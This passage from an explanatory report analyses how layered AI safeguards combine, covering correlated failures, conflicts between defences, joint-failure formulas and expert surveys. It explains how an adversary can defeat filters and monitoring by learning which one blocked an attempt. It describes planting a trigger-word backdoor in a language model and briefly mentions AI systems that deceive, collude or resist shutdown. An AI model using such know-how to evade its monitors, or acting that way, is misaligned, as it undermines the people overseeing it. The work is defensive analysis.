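Dung and Mai restricted their table to general failure modes, which can affect very different techniques. They left out specific ones, such as the possibility that debaters can persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths, which matters only for debate. This is sensible for finding shared weaknesses, but a technique with few entries in the table may still be unreliable.

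The table is most useful for deciding what to examine next. Six of the seven techniques are weak when good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations, so evidence about how often that happens would improve the estimate for almost any combination. The table can also help a developer choose which techniques to keep in reserve, since, as Dung and Mai point out, they need not all operate at once. If models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, a developer could switch to a training method that made this less likely, provided someone had already developed one.

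### Adversaries who make weaknesses coincide

When the online magazine Foom covered Dung and Mai's work, a reader objected that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can cause two failures at once even if they would hardly ever coincide by chance. The article's author accepted the criticism.

The objection is right about probabilities. Suppose the coding agent's filter is weak against rare languages and its monitoring is weak against requests spread over many accounts. Ordinary users might combine the two in one of every 10,000 conversations. A criminal who knows about both weaknesses will open many accounts and write in a rare language every time.

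Measures with different weaknesses can still take more attempts to defeat. Suppose there are 100 possible tricks against the filter and 100 against the monitoring, that one of each works, and that a criminal can use one of each in the same attempt. If a single trick defeated both measures, the criminal would need at most 100 attempts. With different weaknesses, a criminal who can see which measure stopped an attempt can find one trick and then the other in at most 200 attempts. A criminal who sees only that the attempt failed has to find the right pair, which could take 10,000 attempts. Different weaknesses therefore protect the company much more if it doesn't reveal which measure stopped an attempt.

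This reply holds only as long as attempts use up some of the adversary's resources. Account suspensions and identity checks increase the effort an attack takes, while automation and shared tricks reduce it. The reader was thinking of AI systems far more powerful than today's, and accepted that the analysis might help with current ones. If a system is much more capable than the people who designed its safeguards, nobody can confidently estimate how much effort an attack would take.

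The objection also applies to some conditions more than others. An AI system could choose to deceive or collude, and a person could deliberately train a model on insecure code. But an attacker can't control whether judging an answer is easier than producing it. When an adversary can bring about a condition, an analyst should estimate the least effort it would take to make all the measures fail.

### Measures that need other measures

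Some measures do little or nothing until another is in place. The second measure then adds more than it would achieve alone, which is the opposite of overlap.

Suppose one law requires yearly outside audits of AI models, and another gives auditors access to the model itself and to the developer's internal test results. Suppose also that a typical model has 100 serious faults, and that auditors find 15 when they can use only the public version and 60 when they have full access. Without audits, the access law leads to no discoveries, so it is worthless when rated alone, but adding it to the audit law lets auditors find 45 more faults.

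Finding a fault doesn't remove it. Suppose developers grant full access in 90 per cent of cases, auditors with access find 60 per cent of the faults, and developers repair 70 per cent of what the auditors find. Ignoring the few faults that auditors would find without access, the audits remove:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, or about 38 per cent of the faults

Each step depends on the one before it, so the success rates multiply (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378) and about 62 per cent of the faults would remain. Someone who mistook the three steps for layers of defence would multiply the failure rates instead (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012) and conclude that about 1 per cent remained.

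Whistleblower protection supports other measures indirectly. Suppose a company must report serious incidents to a regulator, and could save $5 million by leaving one out. The fine for a false report is $50 million. If employees who speak up can lose their jobs, the chance that the omission is discovered is 5 per cent, so the expected fine is $2.5 million and a company that cared only about money would leave the incident out. If the law protects those employees and the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected fine is $10 million, which is more than the company would save, so it would report the incident.

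Whistleblower protection improves the company's reports by deterring false ones, even if no employee ever contacts the regulator. An evaluator who counted whistleblower complaints might find none and conclude that the protection had achieved nothing. This benefit depends on a duty to report, because without one there would be no false reports to deter.

Evaluators can record such relationships by drawing an arrow from each measure to those that need it. A measure with many outgoing arrows deserves special attention because its failure weakens all the measures that depend on it. For example, if a developer got an exemption from the access law, the audits would find fewer faults and a duty to repair them would achieve less, although both would still be in force.

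### Measures that undercut each other

Rules can also work against each other. Heavy fines for every reported incident give companies a reason to report fewer. A rule that makes a company delete chat logs within a day protects privacy but leaves monitoring staff with little to review.

Researchers have studied such conflicts most systematically in machine learning classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into categories. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", examined how seven defences affect eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Many defences against one risk turned out to raise another:

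- Adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual records, counters that attack but can widen the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups.
- Removing unusual records gets rid of many that an attacker has planted. It can also remove too many records from minority groups, and the model may then memorise other people's records, which exposes them instead.

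The survey proposes two underlying causes, overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting means that a model performs much better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation means that individual training records strongly affect its answers. Defences change how much a model overfits or memorises, and many attacks exploit one or the other.

This gives a rough way to predict interactions that nobody has tested. For instance, fairness training makes a model's outputs more alike for different groups, and attackers can reconstruct training data more easily when those outputs differ. Fairness training should therefore make reconstruction harder, and an experiment supported this. But when factors have opposing effects, someone has to judge which matters most. The survey found no earlier research on 14 of the 56 pairs of defence and risk.

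Whether two defences can work side by side is a separate matter. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, developed a method called Def\Con to predict this without running an experiment. It looks for two causes of conflict: an earlier defence may rely on a weakness that a later one removes, or a later defence may overwrite the earlier one's changes. Defences can act on the data before training, during training, or on the finished model. The method takes two defences in the order in which they act and asks up to three questions about them:

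1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the second change the whole model or all the training data? If so, the method predicts a conflict. If it makes only local changes or none, the method predicts that they are compatible.
3. Does the first rely on a weakness that the second removes, whether on purpose or as a side effect? If so, the method predicts a conflict, and otherwise it predicts that they are compatible.

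Watermarking a model can conflict with removing backdoors from it. To prove later that someone has stolen a model, its owner can plant a pattern in the training data that makes the model respond in a recognisable way. This watermark is technically a backdoor, so if the owner then retrains part of the model to remove backdoors that attackers may have planted, the watermark is likely to go too. In tests on pictures of clothing, the watermark worked 99.9 per cent of the time by itself, but only 10.2 per cent of the time after this retraining.

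The researchers compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, which treats two defences as compatible only if they act at different stages. They measured both methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly.

| Test | Def\Con | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs from earlier studies | 7 correct, balanced accuracy 90% | 4 correct, balanced accuracy 40% |
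| 30 new pairs | 27 correct, balanced accuracy 81% | 16 correct, balanced accuracy 36% |

The paper's text lists the simple rule as correct on 18 of the new pairs, but its tallies add up to 16. The new pairs are the better test because the researchers had refined Def\Con using earlier studies. After they adjusted the defences' settings, one apparent conflict disappeared and the method's balanced accuracy rose to 86 per cent.

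The errors matter more than this average suggests. Before that adjustment, 8 of the 30 new pairs conflicted, and Def\Con wrongly cleared 3 of them. A developer who trusted those predictions would have deployed defences that did not work properly. In one case, adversarial training was followed by pruning, which deletes parts of a model to remove backdoors. Accuracy fell from 77 to 46 per cent on manipulated pictures of clothing, and from 37 per cent to zero on manipulated pictures of faces. The researchers suspect that the parts that stored the backdoor also helped the model to resist manipulation.

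Def\Con has other limits. The main tests used small image classifiers and left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. The method gives only a yes or no, so it can't show whether a small loss in one defence is worth a large gain in another. For three or more defences it mostly checks pairs, and the researchers tried only five sets of three. Its main idea is still useful for other safeguards. Before adding one, a developer can ask whether it would remove something an existing safeguard needs, as deleting chat logs removes records needed for monitoring.

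An interaction can also change with the scale of the attack. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, present a software library that lets researchers test defences against risks that the defences were not designed for. None of the eleven earlier libraries they reviewed could do this. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter language model by adding a trigger word to some of its 67,349 training examples. They then separately tested differential privacy, which is not meant to stop backdoors, and ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place. The table shows how often the trigger worked, with the stricter of two privacy settings.

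| Poisoned examples | No defence | Differential privacy | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| 67 | 99% | 2% | 8% |
| 673 | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% | 8% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned examples, but had almost no effect when there were 3,367. It limits the influence of any single example, which helps little when thousands of examples all train the model to do the same thing. A researcher who had tested only one of these attack sizes would have called the defence either excellent or useless, so the entry for such a pair should record the test conditions as well as the result.

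The two defences have different weaknesses. ONION worked equally well at every attack size, but it depends on the trigger looking out of place, so a more natural phrase might get past it. Differential privacy doesn't depend on the trigger's wording, but it needs the number of poisoned examples to be small. In principle, each could stop some attacks that the other misses, but Waheed and colleagues did not test them together.

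## Calculating a combined effect from separate figures

Developers often know each safeguard's individual failure rate but have never run the safeguards together on the same cases. They can still calculate limits on the joint failure rate, and some knowledge of how the failures coincide narrows those limits. These calculations apply only to redundant measures, which excludes audits and reporting duties.

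### The limits that separate failure rates set

Suppose one measure fails in a share p1 of cases and another in a share p2. Whatever the relation between them, the share of cases in which both fail lies between

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) and min(p1, p2)

Two measures can't both fail more often than the better one fails, which sets the upper limit on how often they fail together. The lower limit matters only for measures so weak that their failure rates add up to more than 100 per cent. If one fails in 70 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent, both must fail in at least 30 per cent of cases.

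If two measures each fail in 10 per cent of cases, both could fail together in 0 to 10 per cent of cases. With ten such measures, the range for all of them failing together is the same. The earlier chatbot's filter missed 20 users in 100 and its monitoring missed 30, so between 0 and 20 could have got past both, and 12 did.

Even these wide limits hold only under two conditions. Both failure rates must refer to the same mix of cases, so a filter's results on casual users cannot be combined with a monitoring team's results on experts. Each measure must also work as well in combination as it does alone. When pruning ruined the adversarial training of an image classifier, the separate figures no longer described how the measures performed, and the limits calculated from those figures were no longer valid.

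### Adding the correlation

For two measures that face the same cases, one more number fixes the joint failure rate exactly. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this standard identity to the safeguards around language models:

joint failure rate = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the separate failure rates, written as fractions, and p1p2 is the joint rate if the failures are independent. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two measures' scores, where a measure scores 1 on a case if it fails and 0 if it works. It is zero if the failures are independent, positive if the measures tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. The square root is the product of the two scores' standard deviations, and multiplying ρ by it gives a share of cases.

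Suppose two measures each fail 10 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.3. The probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent.

| ρ | Both measures fail | Share of the first measure's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 (the minimum) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
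| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.3, the remaining risk is nearly four times what multiplying would give, but the second measure still stops 63 per cent of the cases the first misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second measure helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through. A correlated measure can even be a better choice than an independent one. An independent measure that fails half the time would leave a risk of 5 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for the correlated measure.

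At the same correlation, multiplying the failure rates understates the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the measures are more reliable. If each measure fails in only 1 per cent of cases and ρ is still 0.3, the joint rate is about 0.31 per cent, which is 31 times the 0.01 per cent obtained by multiplication.

When the two failure rates differ, ρ can't reach 1. If p1 is the smaller rate, the maximum is

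√(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

For failure rates of 1 and 50 per cent, the maximum correlation is about 0.10. At that value, the weaker measure catches nothing that the stronger one misses, even though a correlation of 0.10 sounds negligible. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) therefore also reports correlations as a share of their maximum. In the chatbot example, ρ is about 0.33 and its maximum is about 0.76.

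To estimate ρ for a pair of safeguards, a developer has to run both on the same cases, and could then count the joint failures without using the formula. The formula is most useful before such a test, for calculating how much risk would remain at several plausible correlations.

It also assumes that both measures receive the same input. Safeguards often act in sequence, and one may reword a request before the next receives it. The developer then needs the second measure's failure rate on the cases that reach it. Multiplying that by the first measure's failure rate gives the joint rate without assuming independence.

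### Cases that are hard for every measure

Two measures can have correlated failures even if they share no model, data or staff, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose half of all dangerous requests are easy to recognise and half are hard. Each of two filters misses 1 per cent of the easy ones and 19 per cent of the hard ones, or 10 per cent overall. Within each half, their failures are independent. The joint failure rate is then:

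0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.0181

In this example, 1.81 per cent of requests get past both filters, although multiplying the filters' overall failure rates gives 1 per cent. A request that the first filter has missed has a 95 per cent chance of being a hard one, so the second filter's chance of missing it rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

This result comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. For two programs picked at random, the average joint failure rate is:

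(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the filter example, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0081, which again gives 0.0181. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They illustrated the effect of unequal difficulty with two coins that each have a 40 per cent chance of landing tails under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

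Multiplying separate failure rates can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together when a few inputs cause nearly all the failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all programs handle the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, and each remaining input causes between 10 and 70 per cent of programs to fail. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37 per cent, but multiplication predicts only 0.0034 per cent for the pair.

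Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a very reliable system would need. They had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs, so they assumed a distribution in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. With this distribution, the system would need 17 programs to keep the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, rather than the 5 it would need if programs failed independently.

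How often a pair of filters fails together is not enough to predict how often a larger set will. Suppose that, instead of the easy and hard halves, 1 request in 100 gets past every filter anyone can build, and each filter independently misses about 9.1 per cent of the rest. Each filter still fails 10 per cent of the time, and a pair fails together 1.82 per cent of the time, almost the same as before, so a test of two filters could hardly distinguish the two cases. With ten filters, however, the joint failure rate is 1 in 100, whereas with the easy and hard halves it would be about 3 in 100 million.

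The outlook is better if different measures find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is negative if one method tends to do well where the other does badly:

average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

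Suppose the second filter misses 19 per cent of the requests that are easy for the first, and 1 per cent of those that are hard for it. The pair then misses 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019, or 0.19 per cent, of requests, well below the 1 per cent it would miss if the failures were independent. If the second filter instead misses 10 per cent of both kinds, the covariance is zero and both filters miss 1 per cent of requests.

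Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They did expect different methods to have difficulty with at least somewhat different things, which makes the formula for a single method pessimistic. But if the second method is much less reliable overall, one program from each method may do worse together than two programs written by the better method.

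A developer can use this theory by sorting test cases into groups, such as common and rare languages, and recording each measure's failure rate in each group. The developer then multiplies the rates within each group and averages the results, weighted by how common each group is. This gives a better estimate of the combined failure rate than multiplying the overall rates. The estimate will usually still be too low, because difficulty also varies within groups and the measures may share other weaknesses.

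### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

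Each program first had to pass 200 tests, and each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. The chance of such a large excess would then be negligible. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

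Some of the mistakes show how this happened. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This second mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and it made the first program fail in all 37 of those cases too. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other.

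Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who advocated N-version programming, attacked the study together with several former students. They blamed a "casual programming process", light testing and the small size of the programming problem, and argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, identical faults were rare.

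In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles studies that reported failure rates. The six-program study had published no test of independence. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

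The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. Their critics had a better case about how far the result applies, since it came from students solving one small problem. Knight and Leveson had said themselves that it might not extend to other programs.

In the experiment, having three programs vote still cut the average failure rate from 0.07 to 0.004 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent, so the benefit was large but much smaller than multiplying the separate failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so a good average does not guarantee that any particular group is reliable.

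Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, its tendencies are an obvious common cause of failure.

### The beta factor

Independence is hard to confirm by testing when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Multiplying the failure rates of ten mediocre techniques gives a combined rate of one in ten billion, which would take about 46 billion tests to confirm by the same reasoning. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence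 when software must be this reliable.

Engineers often add an explicit allowance for common causes instead. The best-known version is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which became established in nuclear engineering. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. For two measures that each fail in a share p of cases, a simple version of the model is:

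joint failure rate ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers common causes. If each measure fails once in 1,000 cases and β is 5 per cent, both fail in about 51 cases in a million, 50 of them from common causes. Multiplying the two failure rates would give only 1 in a million. The developer would therefore gain much more from removing a common cause than from making separate failures rarer.

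Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. It gives β values between 0.5 and 5 per cent for devices that process signals, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary.

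The model assumes that a common cause disables every component, which limits the value of adding more. If β is about 32 per cent, two measures that each fail 10 per cent of the time will both fail 3.7 per cent of the time. Adding a third lowers the joint failure rate only to 3.3 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below 3.2. The assumption is reasonable if all the measures run on one model, but too pessimistic if the common cause affects only two of them. Risk assessments for American nuclear plants now mostly use models with more parameters, which allow for such partial failures.

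AI developers don't have comparable failure records, and a value of β for valves can't be assumed to hold for chatbot filters. The model also describes causes that arise by chance, whereas an attacker may create one on purpose. A developer can still try several values of β to see how much common-cause failure would invalidate its safety claims.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a different summary, for the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. It converts the joint failure rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all equally reliable, that would produce the same joint rate:

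n = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate failure rates, which for two layers is √(p1p2). For two measures that each fail 10 per cent of the time and fail together 3.7 per cent of the time, n = ln(0.037) / ln(0.1) = 1.43, so they give about as much protection as one and a half independent layers. The two filters with a joint failure rate of 1.81 per cent are equivalent to 1.74 independent layers. Yang measured values of n between about 1.2 and 1.6 for pairs of AI judges.

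If two layers are equally reliable and always fail together, n is 1, the minimum for such a pair. If their failure rates differ, the minimum is higher. With rates of 1 and 50 per cent, n is 1.74 even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each result. The pair of filters with an n of 1.74 has a minimum of 1, so its result indicates substantial independence, although the same n would indicate none for layers with failure rates of 1 and 50 per cent.

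Layers with a high score can also let many dangerous cases through. Two independent layers that each fail half the time score a perfect 2 but miss 25 per cent of dangerous cases, while the pair that scores 1.43 misses only 3.7 per cent. A developer choosing between sets should look first at the joint failure rate, because the index measures how well layers complement each other.

### False alarms add up

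Each extra layer can also stop legitimate requests. A dangerous request gets through only if every layer misses it, but a legitimate one is blocked if any layer objects. If the layers' false alarms are independent, with rates f1, f2 and so on, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)(1 − f3)…

Ten layers that each block 5 per cent of legitimate requests would together block about 40 per cent if their false alarms were independent. Correlation lowers this figure, because layers that block the same legitimate requests block fewer in total. If all ten always raised false alarms together, the combined rate would be only 5 per cent. But layers that overlap on dangerous requests do not necessarily overlap on harmless ones, so a developer has to measure the two separately. Calculating from separate figures can also underestimate false alarms. For seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated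 a combined rate of 60 per cent, but the assembled set refused 83 per cent of legitimate requests.

Legitimate requests usually far outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate can affect many people. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are dangerous, and one filter misses 10 per cent of them and blocks 2 per cent of legitimate requests. Adding a second filter with the same rates, and a correlation of 0.3 between the two filters' misses, would cut the number of missed requests from 100 to 37. If the false alarms are independent, it would also block about 19,600 more legitimate requests, or roughly 310 for each additional dangerous request it stops. That trade-off may be acceptable if the filters are meant to prevent help with biological weapons, but it is hard to justify if they are meant to prevent rude poems.

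A developer can keep the total false-alarm rate down by making each filter less sensitive. If false alarms are independent, each of ten layers can block only about 0.5 per cent of legitimate requests for the total to stay within 5 per cent. But less sensitive filters miss more dangerous requests, so the failure rates measured at the old settings no longer apply. A fair comparison between one layer and ten should therefore hold the total false-alarm rate constant.

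Another option is to block a request only if at least two of three filters object. If errors are independent and each filter has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, this cuts the combined false-alarm rate from 14.3 per cent, the rate when any one filter can block a request, to 0.7 per cent. But it raises the share of dangerous requests that get through from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee identified a further risk of majority voting, which is that adding voters makes a wrong decision more likely on inputs that more than half of all possible programs get wrong.

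## What expert surveys have found about combinations

The formulas for joint failure rates leave out audits, reporting duties and most other organisational and legal measures. Experiments are little help with these either, because researchers can't observe the same year both with and without a whistleblower law, for example. Researchers have therefore turned to experts. Three recent surveys come closest to addressing combined effect, but the experts in them did not estimate how much risk would remain under a specified set of measures.

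### Single ratings and preferred sets

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues appear to have been the first to ask AI experts both to rate measures individually and to choose a preferred set (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). They invited 303 specialists, and 76 replied: 29 in AI safety, 14 in bias and discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 8 in critical infrastructure.

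The researchers first tested a list of 37 measures with 15 people at a workshop in California. No measure was rated "extremely effective", the top rating, by a majority, although the instructions allowed that rating for measures that would leave some risk. The workshop participants concluded that only a portfolio of measures would be enough. The researchers then cut the list to 27 for the main survey.

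The 76 experts considered four systemic risks from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias. For each measure and each risk, they rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the measure would effectively reduce the risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". Finally, they selected "the combination of 10 measures which you estimate would be most effective" against systemic risks in general.

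The table shows the share of experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that a measure would work. Each range runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Agree that it would reduce the risk | Include it in their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 55% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 54% |
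| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 49% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 41–61% | 46% |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 45% |
| Outside assessment of the company's own testing | 63–83% | 45% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% | 42% |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 66–82% | 39% |
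| Basic access for vetted researchers | 68–76% | 36% |
| Harmlessness training | 37–51% | 17% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 16–50% | 9% |

Experts agreed most on incident reporting for three of the four risks, and they chose audits most often for the set of ten. Many said they preferred measures that outsiders can check, because companies have an interest in releasing their models. Several warned against relying too heavily on particular technical fixes.

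Each score is the percentage of experts who agreed that a measure works, not an estimate of how well it works. A measure that all 76 experts expected to remove 1 per cent of the risk would score 100 per cent, while one that half of them expected to remove most of the risk and the other half thought useless would score only 50 per cent. The total also includes experts who answered "I don't know", so an unfamiliar measure gets a low score even if nobody doubts it.

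The question also didn't specify which other measures were already in force. Harmlessness training, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, ranked near the bottom on both questions. But developers already do it, so some experts may have meant only that requiring it by law would change little.

### Measures that changed places

Uuk and colleagues compared the two rankings for signs that experts valued some measures more or less as part of a set than individually. Prohibiting high-stakes applications ranked 24th of the 27 measures by average agreement score across the four risks, but it was the sixth most popular choice for the set of ten. Advanced researcher access fell from 4th by agreement score to 14th by popularity, and basic researcher access fell from 6th to 15th.

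The shifts may be evidence that the measures interact. Prohibitions may work better alongside other measures, while researcher access may add little once audits and outside assessments are in place. But Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey was complex and that the shifts "might reflect response inconsistencies rather than substantive preferences".

Another explanation is that the survey described the prohibition as requiring know-your-customer checks, which were also listed as a separate measure. An expert who chose the prohibition therefore got the checks too and still had nine choices left. Support for researcher access, by contrast, may have been split because it appeared on the list twice. The two versions were chosen by 39 and 36 per cent of experts, so anywhere from 39 to 75 per cent could have chosen at least one. At the upper end, researcher access would have been more popular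 than audits.

How strongly experts feel could also matter. A measure that a third of experts consider essential and the rest dislike will score poorly on average agreement but well when experts pick favourites. For CBRN risks, only 55 per cent agreed that prohibiting high-stakes applications would work, but 34 per cent strongly agreed.

The sample was also small, so the gap between the prohibition at 46 per cent and advanced researcher access at 39 per cent amounts to five people. The mix of specialists affects the totals too, since about 22 of the 29 AI safety experts included audits in their ten, compared with 27 of the other 47. Only six respondents worked in industry, where people are most likely to know which measures depend on the same staff and budget.

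### Why a popular set may not be an effective one

The most popular measures can make a bad combination. Suppose 100 experts each pick two measures. Half pick an audit by a private firm and half pick an audit by a government agency. For their other choice, about a third pick a filter, a third monitoring and a third identity checks. Each audit gets 50 votes and each of the other measures gets about 33. The two audits are therefore the most popular measures, even though they would find many of the same faults and no expert chose both.

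The same problem can arise with the real totals. They show that at least 19 per cent of the panel chose both audits and incident reporting, by the same arithmetic that sets limits on joint failure rates. But they don't show whether any expert chose both of these and whistleblower protections.

Uuk and colleagues recommended eight priority measures, which are the first nine in the table, excluding the prohibition. More than half of the experts agreed that each would work against every risk, and more than 40 per cent included each among the ten measures they chose. But adding up these eight shares shows that the average expert chose only about four of the eight, compared with about three expected from picking ten of the 27 measures at random.

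Some of the eight may also duplicate one another. Audits, risk assessments and outside assessments of testing are all ways to look for dangers before release, and all could miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use the model. Elsewhere on the list, transparent governance and the sharing of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have the same published description, word for word. An expert who relied on those descriptions would have had no reason to choose both.

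The share of experts who include a measure therefore reflects how popular it is. To estimate a combined effect, the experts would have had to give a level of risk with and without a particular set of measures. Because they had to choose a fixed number, they also couldn't answer that five measures would be enough or that all 27 would be too few.

The experts' written comments contain some of the information missing from the totals. One workshop participant thought audits are powerful only if someone has set a risk threshold, meaning an acceptable level of risk, and can stop the release of models that fail. At least 19 per cent of the main panel chose audits without thresholds. If the participant is right, those sets might achieve much less than those experts hoped, unless the regulator would have stopped the failing models anyway.

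Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This makes the answers comparable, since two experts cannot differ merely because they expect audits of different quality. But it also rules out some of the most likely causes of several measures failing together. For example, a regulator with too few staff could weaken audits, incident reporting and risk thresholds all at once. Uuk and colleagues accept that the assumption may have made the measures look more effective than they would be, and several participants objected to how much depended on it.

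### Risk with and without an unspecified package

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues did ask experts for levels of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the other participants' anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

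From a list of 24 risks, each expert assessed only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new mitigations specific to AI. The second, "pragmatic mitigations", is described only as "organizations & governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

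The estimates resemble a combined effect because they include a level of risk before the package and another after it. The starting point is a world with today's measures already in force, so the difference represents what further efforts would add. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophe for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
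|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | About 40% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 17% | 7% | About 60% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | About 45% |

Experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. With a package of pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. The experts therefore expected the package to help a good deal but still leave far more risk than most industries would accept.

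The largest falls, in percentage points, came mostly among the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest that these risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that they may have had further to fall, but their design cannot separate these explanations. Competitive dynamics stands out when reductions are measured as a share of each initial risk, which allows for some of the difference in starting points. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12 to 22 per cent.

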